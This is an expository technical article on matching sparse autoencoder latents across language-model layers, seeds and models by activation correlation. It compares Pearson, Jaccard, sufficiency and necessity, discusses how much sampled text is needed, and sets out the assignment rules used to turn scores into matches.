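# Matching sparse autoencoder latents across layers and dictionaries by activation correlation

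## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of comparing their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Each part corresponds to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, which is zero on most inputs and positive on a few, such as the word "panic". A latent "fires" when it is positive. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for every layer of the model, and nothing in that training links a latent at one layer to a latent at the next. To follow a "panic" latent through the model, or to check whether a second training run produces it again, researchers have to match latents after training. One way is to match them by activation correlation, which means running the same text through both autoencoders and pairing the latents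 whose activations rise and fall together.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector is called the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens' streams, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* how each block reads from the stream by applying a linear map and writes to it by adding its result. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the blocks so far have added.

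Whatever a block adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. Some blocks probably do this, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and attention heads that read information and write back its negative. If a direction in the stream stands for "panic" after layer 2, it may well still be there after layer 3, so it makes sense to look for a "panic" latent in both places. It also follows that the individual coordinates of the stream have no particular meaning. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour.

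According to a widely held hypothesis, a language model represents features as directions in its activation space, has far more features than dimensions, and uses only a small fraction of those features on any one token (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*). A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions.

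### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A *feature* is a property that the model represents, while a *latent* is one unit of an autoencoder, which may or may not pick up a feature cleanly. Early papers used "feature" for both, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) adopted "latent" in *Gemma Scope* to end the ambiguity. The distinction matters for matching because a match is supposed to help determine whether two latents pick up the same feature.

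The autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation vector on one token, with n entries, and f(x) is a list of M non-negative numbers, one per latent, where M is much larger than n. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of latent i, and it sets how strongly the latent responds to x. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector d_i, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. Written out latent by latent, the decoder is just a weighted sum:

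x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_M(x) d_M

Most of the terms are zero on any given token. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and M is its width.

Training usually minimises a loss of the form

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction, S penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The average number of latents active on a token is the dictionary's L0. The function σ comes in several versions:

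- ReLU replaces negative values with zero, usually alongside an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations.
- TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU zeroes any value below a learned threshold, one per latent, and leaves larger values alone.

The choice of activation function and sparsity penalty affects when a latent fires and how strongly, which are the data that activation matching uses. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an L1 penalty shrinks all positive activations towards zero. Under TopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on how strongly the other latents respond to that token. Plain ReLU tends to let through weak activations on tokens where the feature is absent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed the JumpReLU threshold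 in *Jumping Ahead* to avoid this problem. Two autoencoders could therefore find the same direction, but their latents for it could fire on partly different sets of tokens.

Some latents, called dead latents, never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died during training when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. A dead latent still has a decoder vector, so a method that compares weights will match it to another latent, but a method that compares activations can't, because the latent never activates.

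### Why a latent's index carries no meaning

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) traces a "panic" latent through successive layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The latent is number 21891 in the dictionary for layer 0, 19235 at layer 1, 20272 at layer 2, 18762 at layer 3, 17895 at layer 4 and 21017 at layer 5. The numbers follow no pattern, and there is no reason to expect one.

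The weighted sum above does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the rows of W_enc together with their biases and thresholds, and the columns of W_dec in the same way, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a "shuffled" copy that has the same latents and computes the same function as the original, although its weight matrices may look very different. A dictionary of M latents has M! such orderings, all with the same training loss. Comparing latents by index could therefore make two dictionaries that differ only in order look unrelated.

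With ReLU, latents can also be rescaled. Multiplying a latent's encoder vector and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder vector by the same number leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. The usual remedy is to keep every decoder vector at length one during training. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used permutation and rescaling in a basic sanity check that any matching procedure should pass. The check permutes and rescales the latents in a copy of an autoencoder, then tests whether the procedure recovers the permutation.

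Two dictionaries differ in more than the order and scale of their latents. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed (the random starting point), and many latents in one had no close counterpart in the other. So a researcher needs a measure of how alike two latents are, and has to allow for latents that have no match.

### What two dictionaries have in common

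Public collections provide many dictionaries to compare. Gemma Scope, a collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 autoencoders in its main release, and over 2,000 including versions with different sparsity. For layer 12 of the 2B model, it has residual-stream dictionaries of seven widths, from about 16,000 latents to about a million. Choosing just one dictionary of about 16,000 latents per layer gives 425,984 latents across that model's 26 layers, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). The successor collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of Gemma 3 models at five sizes up to 27B.

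Any measure of likeness has to rest on something that both dictionaries share, and what they share depends on how they differ.

| What differs | Coordinate space | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, width or sparsity | Identical | Same |
| Layer (residual stream) | Same dimensions, related by the blocks in between | Same |
| Position within a layer | Sometimes different dimensions | Same |
| Training checkpoint | Same dimensions, but directions may have moved | Same |
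| Model | No common coordinates | Same if the tokenizers agree, otherwise only the text |

When two autoencoders differ only in seed, width or sparsity, they learn from the same vectors, so comparing their decoder vectors is valid. One dictionary may still be worse than the other. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a badly chosen L0 makes an autoencoder learn the wrong directions. If so, a latent may have no match because one of the two dictionaries is wrong.

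The idea that different layers share a space is partly an assumption. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which keeps the stream similar between neighbouring layers, but Balcells and colleagues warned in 2024 that its internal organisation might drift over several layers or change abruptly. They tried comparing decoder vectors and dropped the approach after unpromising early results. In 2025, Laptev and colleagues found the same comparison valuable and built their method on it. Dictionaries can also share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains part of the good agreement others had reported between the decoder vectors of adjacent layers.

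Within a layer, comparing latents by their weights can be impossible. Laptev and colleagues note that Gemma Scope's attention autoencoders work on vectors with 2,048 entries and its residual-stream autoencoders on vectors with 2,304. Cosine similarity is undefined between vectors of different dimensions. But both autoencoders assign every latent an activation on every token. Recording these activations over a fixed set of tokens gives each latent a firing pattern, a list with one entry per token. These lists can be compared even when the autoencoders' input dimensions differ.

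The contrast is sharpest for separate models. Suppose we rotate a model as described earlier, so that each activation x becomes Rx for some rotation matrix R, and rotate its autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors to match. Rotation preserves the inner product between an encoder vector and an activation, so every latent fires on the same tokens with the same strength. But each decoder vector d becomes Rd, and for a random rotation in thousands of dimensions, the cosine between d and Rd will usually be close to zero. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, compared two transformers of identical design that had learned the same task from different random weights, and reported that the rotation between their activation spaces was consistent with one drawn uniformly at random.

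This is why comparisons between models rely on activations. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) used activation correlation to align latents from the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared models with different architectures, transformers and Mambas. If two models split text into different tokens, a researcher must first decide which token positions correspond.

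Comparing latents by their firing patterns on shared tokens requires running the model over a lot of text, enough for rare latents to fire a reasonable number of times, whereas decoder vectors are available as soon as training ends. The result is also established only for the text used.

### Three meanings of "the same latent"

Balcells and colleagues reported a correlation of between 0.96 and 0.99 from each of their six "panic" latents to the next one in the chain. It is natural to say that this is the same latent at successive layers, but that could mean at least three things:

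- **Same firing:** the two latents are active on the same tokens, with proportional strength.
- **Same direction:** their decoder vectors point the same way.
- **Same effect:** removing either one changes the model's output in the same way.

The correlations establish the first for "panic" but don't settle the other two. The latents' written labels don't help much, since GPT-3.5 described one of the six as instances of the word "panic" and another as words about urgency or crisis. Testing for the same effect requires an intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a typical procedure, which splits the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and an error term, sets one latent to zero, leaves the error term unchanged, and runs the rest of the model.

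Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, worked out how these senses relate for two dictionaries at the same place in a model. They proved that firing and direction are independent, even when both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly. For example, one latent might add the "panic" direction only in news stories, and another might add the same direction only in text about operating systems, where a "kernel panic" is a kind of crash. Their decoder vectors are identical, but they never fire together. If two features always occur together, their latents will have the same firing pattern while writing perpendicular directions.

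The effect on the output depends on both. If removing a latent is a small enough change, and if the output responds to a given change in the same linear way on every input, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

similarity of effect = similarity of firing × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

where d_j and d_k are the two decoder vectors and the matrix J converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. Since a cosine cannot exceed one, similarity of firing puts a ceiling on similarity of effect. It does not put a floor under it. Two latents with a firing similarity of 0.97 have an effect similarity of only about 0.19 if the cosine is 0.2. Nor can one simply use the cosine of the raw decoder vectors instead, because J may send two perpendicular directions to the same change in the output. Real models are not linear, and when J varies from input to input the ceiling becomes a weighted measure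 of joint firing. Under the small-change approximation, though, two latents that never fire on the same token still have an effect similarity of zero.

Li's experiments give some idea of how much the three senses differ in trained networks, though only in image models. He trained five autoencoders from different seeds in each of three settings, on layers of the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired latents across seeds by decoder direction. He then removed a latent, separately removed its partner, and counted the pair as a success if the squared difference between the two output changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs succeeded, depending on the setting. Matching by decoder vectors does not explain all the failures at the low end, since Li's one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner even when no good one exists. For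 a cleaner demonstration, he made a copy of each autoencoder, keeping the decoder vectors but shuffling the encoder vectors among the latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly one, but no pair succeeded.

Li also derived what two latents must have in common to make the same contribution at the layer where they sit. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

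1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine of the firing patterns, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths (r = 1), the difference stays within a quarter only if c × ρ is at least 0.875, so neither a shared direction nor a shared firing pattern can make up for the lack of the other. On Li's first set of test images, this quantity mispredicted the outcome of the removal test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, against 3.4% for a rule that used only the cosines of the decoder and encoder vectors. He added the better rule after seeing the main results, so the size of its advantage is less secure than the reason for it.

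## Measuring how strongly two latents' activations correlate

Li's ρ measures how similarly two latents fire by taking the cosine of their firing patterns. Balcells and colleagues used four other measures for GPT-2 small: Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity. All four compare the two latents' activations on one fixed list of tokens. They tend to give similar scores for close matches, but their scores can differ widely when one latent fires on many more tokens than the other.

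### The four measures

Take N tokens. Let x_t be the upstream latent's activation on token t, and y_t the downstream latent's activation on the same token. If x̄ and ȳ are the two averages over all N tokens, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_t − x̄)² × Σ (y_t − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation r equals 1 when two latents' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and it is close to 0 when the latents fire independently. Multiplying all of one latent's activations by ten leaves r unchanged, which is useful because some latents have much larger activations than others.

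The other three measures only count firings. Suppose the upstream latent fires on A tokens, the downstream latent on B tokens, and both together on C tokens. Then

sufficiency = C / A

necessity = C / B

Jaccard = C / (A + B − C)

Sufficiency is the share of the upstream latent's firings on which the downstream latent also fires. Necessity is the share of the downstream latent's firings on which the upstream latent also fires. Jaccard similarity is symmetric in the two latents and equals the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.

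Researchers also use such counts within a single dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses Jaccard to look for redundant latents, and reports that in one autoencoder for the image model CLIP, about 1,700 latents had a Jaccard above 0.5 with their closest sibling in the hierarchy. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists several other scores, including the overlap coefficient and the simple matching coefficient. The overlap coefficient divides C by the smaller of A and B, so it equals the larger of sufficiency and necessity. The simple matching coefficient is the share of tokens on which two latents agree, including the tokens on which neither fires. It is useless for rare latents, because two latents that each fire on 1,000 of 10 million tokens, but never together, still agree on 99.98% of the tokens.

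### How Pearson relates to the counts

Suppose a latent is simply on or off, with an activation of 1 or 0. The average activations are then A/N and B/N, the average of x_t y_t is C/N, and the Pearson formula becomes

r = (N C − A B) / √( A B (N − A)(N − B) )

Statisticians call this the phi coefficient. The quantity AB/N is the number of joint firings that chance would produce if the two latents fired independently. When both latents are rare, N − A and N − B are almost equal to N. If C is also much larger than AB/N, subtracting AB makes little difference, which leaves

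r ≈ C / √(A B) = √( C/A × C/B ) = √(sufficiency × necessity)

Suppose that, over 10 million tokens, an upstream latent fires on 1,000, a downstream latent fires on 900, and both fire on 855. If they fired independently, the expected number of joint firings would be 0.09. Sufficiency is 0.855 and necessity is 0.95, so the approximation gives a Pearson correlation of 0.9012, which matches the exact formula to four decimal places. Jaccard similarity is 855/1,045, or 0.82.

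Now suppose the upstream latent is general and fires on 10,000 tokens that mention money, while the downstream latent is specific and fires on the 1,000 of those tokens that mention dollars. Necessity is 1, because the dollar latent never fires without the money latent, but sufficiency and Jaccard are both only 0.1. Pearson is about 0.32. That is the highest value this pair can have, because the maximum for two rare on/off latents is the square root of the ratio of their frequencies.

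A Pearson correlation of 0.32 can also occur when neither latent fires on every token where the other does. For example, two latents that each fire on 1,000 tokens, 316 of them shared, get this score.

| Pair (10 million tokens) | Pearson | Jaccard | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match: 1,000 and 900 firings, 855 joint | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| Specific inside general: 10,000 and 1,000 firings, 1,000 joint | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
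| Partial overlap: 1,000 firings each, 316 joint | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sufficiency and necessity distinguish these last two cases much more clearly than Jaccard does. For rare on/off latents, Jaccard adds little to the Pearson correlation r, because it must lie between r² and r/(2 − r). At r = 0.9, that range is 0.81 to 0.82.

### When firing strength varies

Real activations are not all 1 or 0. For rare latents the averages x̄ and ȳ are close to zero, so Pearson is close to the plain cosine of the two firing patterns, and the cosine splits into two factors:

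r ≈ √(p × q) × s

Here p is the share of the upstream latent's total squared activation that falls on tokens where both latents fire, q is the same share for the downstream latent, and s is the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations on only those tokens. If both latents are binary, p is sufficiency, q is necessity and s is 1.

The first factor means that strong firings count for more than weak ones. Suvorikova and colleagues proved this for a broad latent that splits into several narrow ones in another dictionary. If each narrow latent copies the broad latent's activation on its own part of the inputs, its cosine with the broad latent is the square root of its share of the squared activation. Suppose the money latent fires twice as strongly on dollars as on other currencies. The dollar latent has a tenth of the firings but 31% of the squared activation, so the Pearson correlation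 is 0.55, compared with 0.32 if the money latent fired equally strongly on all currencies.

The second factor lowers Pearson when two latents fire on the same tokens but respond strongly to different ones. For example, if two latents fire on exactly the same tokens, and each independently has strength 1 on half of them and strength 4 on the other half, then Jaccard, sufficiency and necessity are all 1, but Pearson is about 0.74.

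This probably accounts for a pattern that Wang and colleagues found in 2024. They ran a million tokens of web text through the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size, and recorded each Pythia latent's highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent. Pairs with scores near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a particular prefix, letter or punctuation mark. Pairs that responded to more complex themes typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the lowest-scoring pairs were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o's ratings of each latent's complexity showed the same trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents can share a theme but fire most strongly on different examples of it. So a pair with a correlation of 0.6 may be as close in meaning as a pair with 0.98, and using the same cut-off for every latent will favour those that respond to individual words.

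### Computing billions of correlations

Balcells and colleagues had 12 dictionaries of 24,576 latents each. Comparing each latent with every latent in the next dictionary means comparing about 6.6 billion pairs (11 × 24,576²). Over 10 million tokens, the latents have roughly 3 trillion activations, which was too many to store.

They didn't need to store them, because multiplying out the Pearson formula gives

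r = (N Σxy − Σx Σy) / √( (N Σx² − (Σx)²) × (N Σy² − (Σy)²) )

and everything on the right is either N or a sum over tokens. A program can add up these sums a batch at a time and throw each batch away. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the procedure is:

1. Run 32 passages of 128 tokens through the model and through both autoencoders.
2. Add the batch's contribution to the running totals. Each latent needs a sum and a sum of squares, and each pair of latents needs a sum of products.
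3. After the last batch, which for 10 million tokens is about the 2,400th, put the totals into the formula.

The same procedure yields the other three measures by keeping running counts of firings and joint firings. The sums of products take the most resources, since each pair of layers needs about 604 million of them. The four scores for all pairs took up about 100 gigabytes, and Balcells and colleagues set every score below 0.1 to zero before going further. Bussmann and Leask compared decoder vectors instead in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, partly because of the resources that comparing activations requires.

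### Deciding when a latent fires

Counting how often latents fire requires a threshold for what counts as firing. Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as active only when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum over 17.5 million tokens, instead of using the more obvious rule of any activation above zero. They chose a relative threshold because the maxima vary so widely that one latent might never reach a fixed value that another exceeds almost all the time. Pearson correlation needs no threshold, and they computed it from the activations themselves.

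The threshold changes what the count-based measures mean. A necessity of 1 now means that whenever the downstream latent reaches a fifth of its maximum, the upstream latent reaches a fifth of its own. An upstream latent at 15% of its maximum counts as silent. The threshold also depends on a single extreme token. If one odd token doubles a latent's recorded maximum, the threshold doubles too, and firings between the old and new thresholds no longer count. If the latent's true partner in the next layer had no such outlier, their sufficiency or necessity falls even though both latents respond to ordinary text as before. Balcells and colleagues describe the choice of thresholds as crucial.

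### How many tokens are enough

A latent that fires once in a million tokens will fire only about ten times in a sample of 10 million. Balcells and colleagues warned that a pair's correlation may be spurious if the two latents fire together fewer than about ten times. They found that between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together ten or fewer times in 2 million tokens, and 86% did in 10 million.

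Most of those pairs are presumably unrelated, so more text would not help. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1,000 of 10 million tokens should fire on the same token about 0.1 times on average. Pearson correlation can therefore hardly detect latents that fire together less often than chance. If these two latents never fired on the same token because the model represented their features as mutually exclusive, their correlation would be −0.0001, which is hard to distinguish from the zero of an unrelated pair.

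To check whether 10 million tokens were enough, Balcells and colleagues repeated the Pearson calculation with 100 million. The two runs had a 97.7% overlap in the pairs with no joint firings, and the scores differed by 0.00019 on average, so they concluded that the smaller sample was sufficient. This is convincing for typical pairs, but those score close to zero in both samples and would not be matched anyway. An average difference of 0.00019 would still allow one pair in every 2,600 to change by 0.5. Since each latent has 24,576 candidate partners, its best match could easily be among the pairs that changed. A better test would compare only the high-scoring pairs, or count how many latents have the same best partner in both samples.

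The estimated sufficiency for an individual pair is less certain when the upstream latent fires only a few times. If the upstream latent fires ten times and the downstream latent also fires on nine of those occasions, the estimate is 0.9, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. With 855 joint firings out of 1,000, the interval is about 0.83 to 0.88.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if tokens were independent draws. Suppose all ten firings come from copies of one software licence. Two latents might respond to the same word in that licence for unrelated reasons and score a perfect 1, but the evidence for the match would effectively come from one document. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore resample whole documents instead of tokens. They draw documents with replacement from the original collection, recalculate the scores, repeat this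 many times and take an interval from the spread.

Resampling documents to get confidence intervals works well when the sample is representative. In simulations where the true value was known, between 94.5% and 95.5% of the nominal 95% intervals contained it. The method fails when a rare kind of document has a large effect on the result. In one simulation, one document in 200 was of the rare kind, and 200 samples of 64 documents each were drawn. The rare kind was missing from 145 of the samples, and all 145 gave intervals that missed the true value. With 1,024 documents per sample, 92.5% of the intervals contained it. The scores in these simulations came from optimal transport, which spreads a latent's weight over several partners, but a Pearson correlation has the same problem because resampling can't add documents that were never in the sample.

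Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used far less text than Balcells and colleagues. They paired latents from different models by their highest activation correlation, using 22,500 tokens for most of the Gemma comparisons and 10,000 for a pair of Llama models. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice in 22,500 tokens. In one check they used 90,000 tokens and got similar overall similarity scores for whole sets of pairs. Those scores could stay the same even if many latents changed partners, so the check provides little evidence about whether any particular pair is right.

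### Latents that fire almost everywhere

The counts can be badly misleading for latents that fire on most tokens. Two independent latents that each fire on 90% of tokens fire together on 81% of tokens. Sufficiency and necessity are then both 0.9 and Jaccard is 0.82, the same as in the close match above, but Pearson is 0. The square-root approximation fails here because it drops the term for chance overlap, and all of the overlap between these two latents is due to chance.

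Two unrelated latents can score highly even if only one of them fires on most tokens. If a downstream latent fires on 90% of tokens, every unrelated upstream latent will have a sufficiency of about 0.9. The simple remedy is to compare sufficiency with the downstream latent's overall firing rate, and necessity with the upstream latent's. A threshold at 20% of the maximum activation also helps if the common latent fires only weakly on most tokens.

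Broad latents like this can account for much of an autoencoder's activation. In Suvorikova and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 small, between 6 and 11 latents accounted for about half of the total squared activation. The corresponding latents in all their larger models fired in at least 192 of 256 test documents, often on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of".

These latents are also where it matters whether a researcher subtracts the averages. The uncentred version of Pearson is the cosine of the raw firing patterns:

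ρ = Σ x_t y_t / √( Σ x_t² × Σ y_t² )

Suvorikova and colleagues use it as their main activation score, and it is the same quantity as Li's ρ. For non-negative activations it is never below zero. The exact relation between the two is

r = (ρ − m_x m_y) / √( (1 − m_x²)(1 − m_y²) )

where m_x is the upstream latent's average activation divided by its root mean square activation, and m_y is the same for the downstream latent. For an on/off latent, m_x is the square root of its firing rate. If both latents fire on one token in 10,000, the subtracted term m_x m_y is only 0.0001, and it makes no practical difference which version one uses. If both fire independently on 90% of tokens, ρ is 0.9 and r is 0.

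Suvorikova and colleagues computed both scores for five very small autoencoders, trained with different seeds on a model of children's stories. For each score, they found the best one-to-one pairing between each pair of dictionaries. Paired latents averaged about 0.57 with the uncentred score and 0.48 with Pearson. A gap this large is expected here, because each autoencoder had 64 latents with 16 active on every token, so the average latent fired on a quarter of tokens. In a GPT-2 small autoencoder that Bussmann and Leask trained, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 43, the average latent fires on about one token in 570. The gap should be negligible for most latents in a dictionary like this, but it will not be for the few that fire on nearly every token.

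### Latents that share a token but not a property

A token's activation vector contains information about the words before it, so two latents can fire on the same punctuation mark for different reasons. In an example from Lan and colleagues, one latent fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" and another fires on the one in "that cat ate!". The first might be responding to names and the second to food.

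Given enough text, correlation should separate the name latent from the food latent, since they activate most strongly on different exclamation marks. How well it separates them depends on their activations on the other exclamation marks. Suppose a text has 10,000 exclamation marks. The name latent activates at 6 on 500 of them, the food latent activates at 6 on a different 500, and each activates weakly, at 1, on all the others. Their Pearson correlation is about 0.55, even though they never activate strongly on the same exclamation mark. If any positive activation counts as a firing, sufficiency and necessity are both 1. With a threshold at 20% of the maximum, both are 0, so the threshold gives the right answer in this case, while the Pearson correlation is ambiguous.

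Lan and colleagues dealt with the problem by discarding pairs in which a latent's five strongest activations included punctuation, a space, a new line or an end-of-text marker. They tested a narrower version of this filter on two autoencoders trained from different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. Before filtering, the decoder vectors of the paired latents had a similarity of 0.73 on a measure that allows for rotation. Dropping pairs that fired on full stops and padding raised it to 0.94, while dropping pairs that fired on seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The punctuation pairs therefore seem to be worse matches, though the reason is less clear. Lan and colleagues suggest mixed-up properties and too little text as possible reasons.

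Latents might also correlate merely because the same words appear in both models' input. An autoencoder can learn a latent for a single token even from a network with random weights. As a control, Lan and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of Pythia-70m in which they had randomised all weights except the token embeddings, and matched the latents with those of the real model. About 1% of pairs survived their filters, and those pairs showed little similarity in how their decoder vectors were arranged. When they compared real models using autoencoders they had trained themselves on the same limited amount of data, usually only 2% to 4% of pairs survived, which is a modest difference. The difference in similarity is better evidence that the surviving matches between real models reflect more than the text.

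As with the "panic" latents, automatic labels aren't enough to judge whether a match is good. Balcells and colleagues list a pair with a Pearson correlation of 0.99 in which GPT-3.5 described one latent as words about padding or cushioning and the other as objects with flat surfaces. The first latent actually responds to the words "pad" and "pads". Another pair, with a correlation of 0.71, has one label about the surname "Mul" and another about the Indian city of Varanasi. To tell whether that is a bad match or a bad description, one has to read the text on which the latents fire.

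### Changing the text

All four measures depend on the corpus as well as on the latents. If we run the money and dollar latents from the earlier example on American financial news, where dollars account for 9,000 of the 10,000 mentions of money, their Pearson correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.95, even though the autoencoders are unchanged. A pair that looked like a general latent and a special case of it now looks like a near-perfect match.

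In practice, the effect on averages is small, but many relationships between individual latents change. Suvorikova and colleagues ran their children's-story autoencoders on stories with animal words and on stories with family words. Under the best one-to-one pairing, the average Pearson correlation was 0.477 on the first set and 0.476 on the second. The share of latents that had a partner with an uncentred score of at least 0.7 fell from 31% to 29%. To test individual relationships, they used their transport method, which divides a latent's weight among partners. For each of seven combinations of model and dictionary width, they ran 120 tests of whether the share assigned to particular partners differed between the two topics. Between 55 and 91 of the 120 tests found a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

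Lan and colleagues also switched the corpus from OpenWebText to RedPajama, and the overall similarity between their paired dictionaries stayed about the same. However, both corpora contain a broad mixture of text, and the comparison again covered whole sets of pairs. It gives little idea of what would happen to a particular match on a specialised corpus such as court opinions or computer code, which may contain only one of the contexts that activate a general latent.

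## Rules that turn similarity scores into matches

The calculation above gives a score to each pair of one upstream and one downstream latent. To claim that a particular latent at layer 3 continues the "panic" latent from layer 2, a researcher also needs a rule for picking pairs. Rules based on different assumptions about whether latents split or merge between dictionaries can pick different pairs from the same scores.

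### Five rules

- Nearest neighbour pairs each upstream latent with its highest-scoring downstream latent. Several upstream latents can merge into one partner, but none can split. Starting from the downstream latents reverses this.
- Mutual nearest neighbour keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's highest scorer. It rules out both splits and merges, and leaves some latents unmatched.
- Top-k pairs each upstream latent with its k highest scorers. It allows splits, but gives every latent k partners whether or not it has split.
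- A score threshold keeps every pair that reaches a cut-off, so latents can split, merge or have no match at all.
- One-to-one assignment gives every upstream latent a different downstream partner, and chooses the pairing with the highest total score. It assumes that latents never split or merge and that all of them have a counterpart.

There are too many one-to-one pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn described in 1955, finds the best one in time that grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary width.

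Suppose two upstream latents, u1 and u2, have these correlations with two downstream latents, v1 and v2:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| u2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both u1 and u2 with v1. A simple one-to-one rule takes the best pair, u1–v1, first, which leaves u2 with v2 and gives a total of 1.00. The optimal assignment pairs u1 with v2 and u2 with v1 for a total of 1.45, but it excludes u1–v1, the best single pair in the table. This would be the wrong choice if u1 and v1 were the "panic" latents at two successive layers.

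With a cut-off of 0.5, the rules also disagree about how many matches there are:

| Rule | Matches at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 3 (u1–v1, u1–v2, u2–v1) |
| Nearest neighbour, from upstream | 2 (u1–v1, u2–v1) |
| Optimal assignment | 2 (u1–v2, u2–v1) |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | 1 (u1–v1) |
| Best pair first | 1 (u1–v1) |

Nearest neighbour and optimal assignment both report two matches, but only u2–v1 appears in both lists.

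### Where the method comes from

Matching by activation correlation predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used it in *Convergent Learning* to match neurons across image networks. They trained four networks of the same design from different random starting weights, with test accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. They correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, then matched the units both by nearest neighbour and by optimal one-to-one assignment.

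The two rules agreed for most units, especially those with high correlations. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one rule has to pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated unit.

The share of units without a match above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Some of these units may still have corresponded to a combination of units in the other network. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many. The predictions used an average of only 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers, the predictions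 were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

For sparse autoencoders, the choice between these two rules seems to matter less. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose applied both rules to the encoder and decoder vectors of dictionaries trained with different seeds. Most latents had the same similarity score under either rule, and the share counted as common to both dictionaries hardly changed.

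### Dividing a latent among several partners

Suppose a latent splits into two latents in the other dictionary, each with half of the original's squared activation. Each half then has an uncentred score of √½, or about 0.71, with the original. A one-to-one assignment can match the original to only one half, so the other half has to be matched to some leftover latent.

The optimal transport method of Suvorikova and colleagues can use both. It gives each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then looks for a way to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other, favoring moves between similar latents. For example, two of their children's-story autoencoders each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method moved 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A one-to-one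 rule would have matched the pair without showing that the second latent had more weight.

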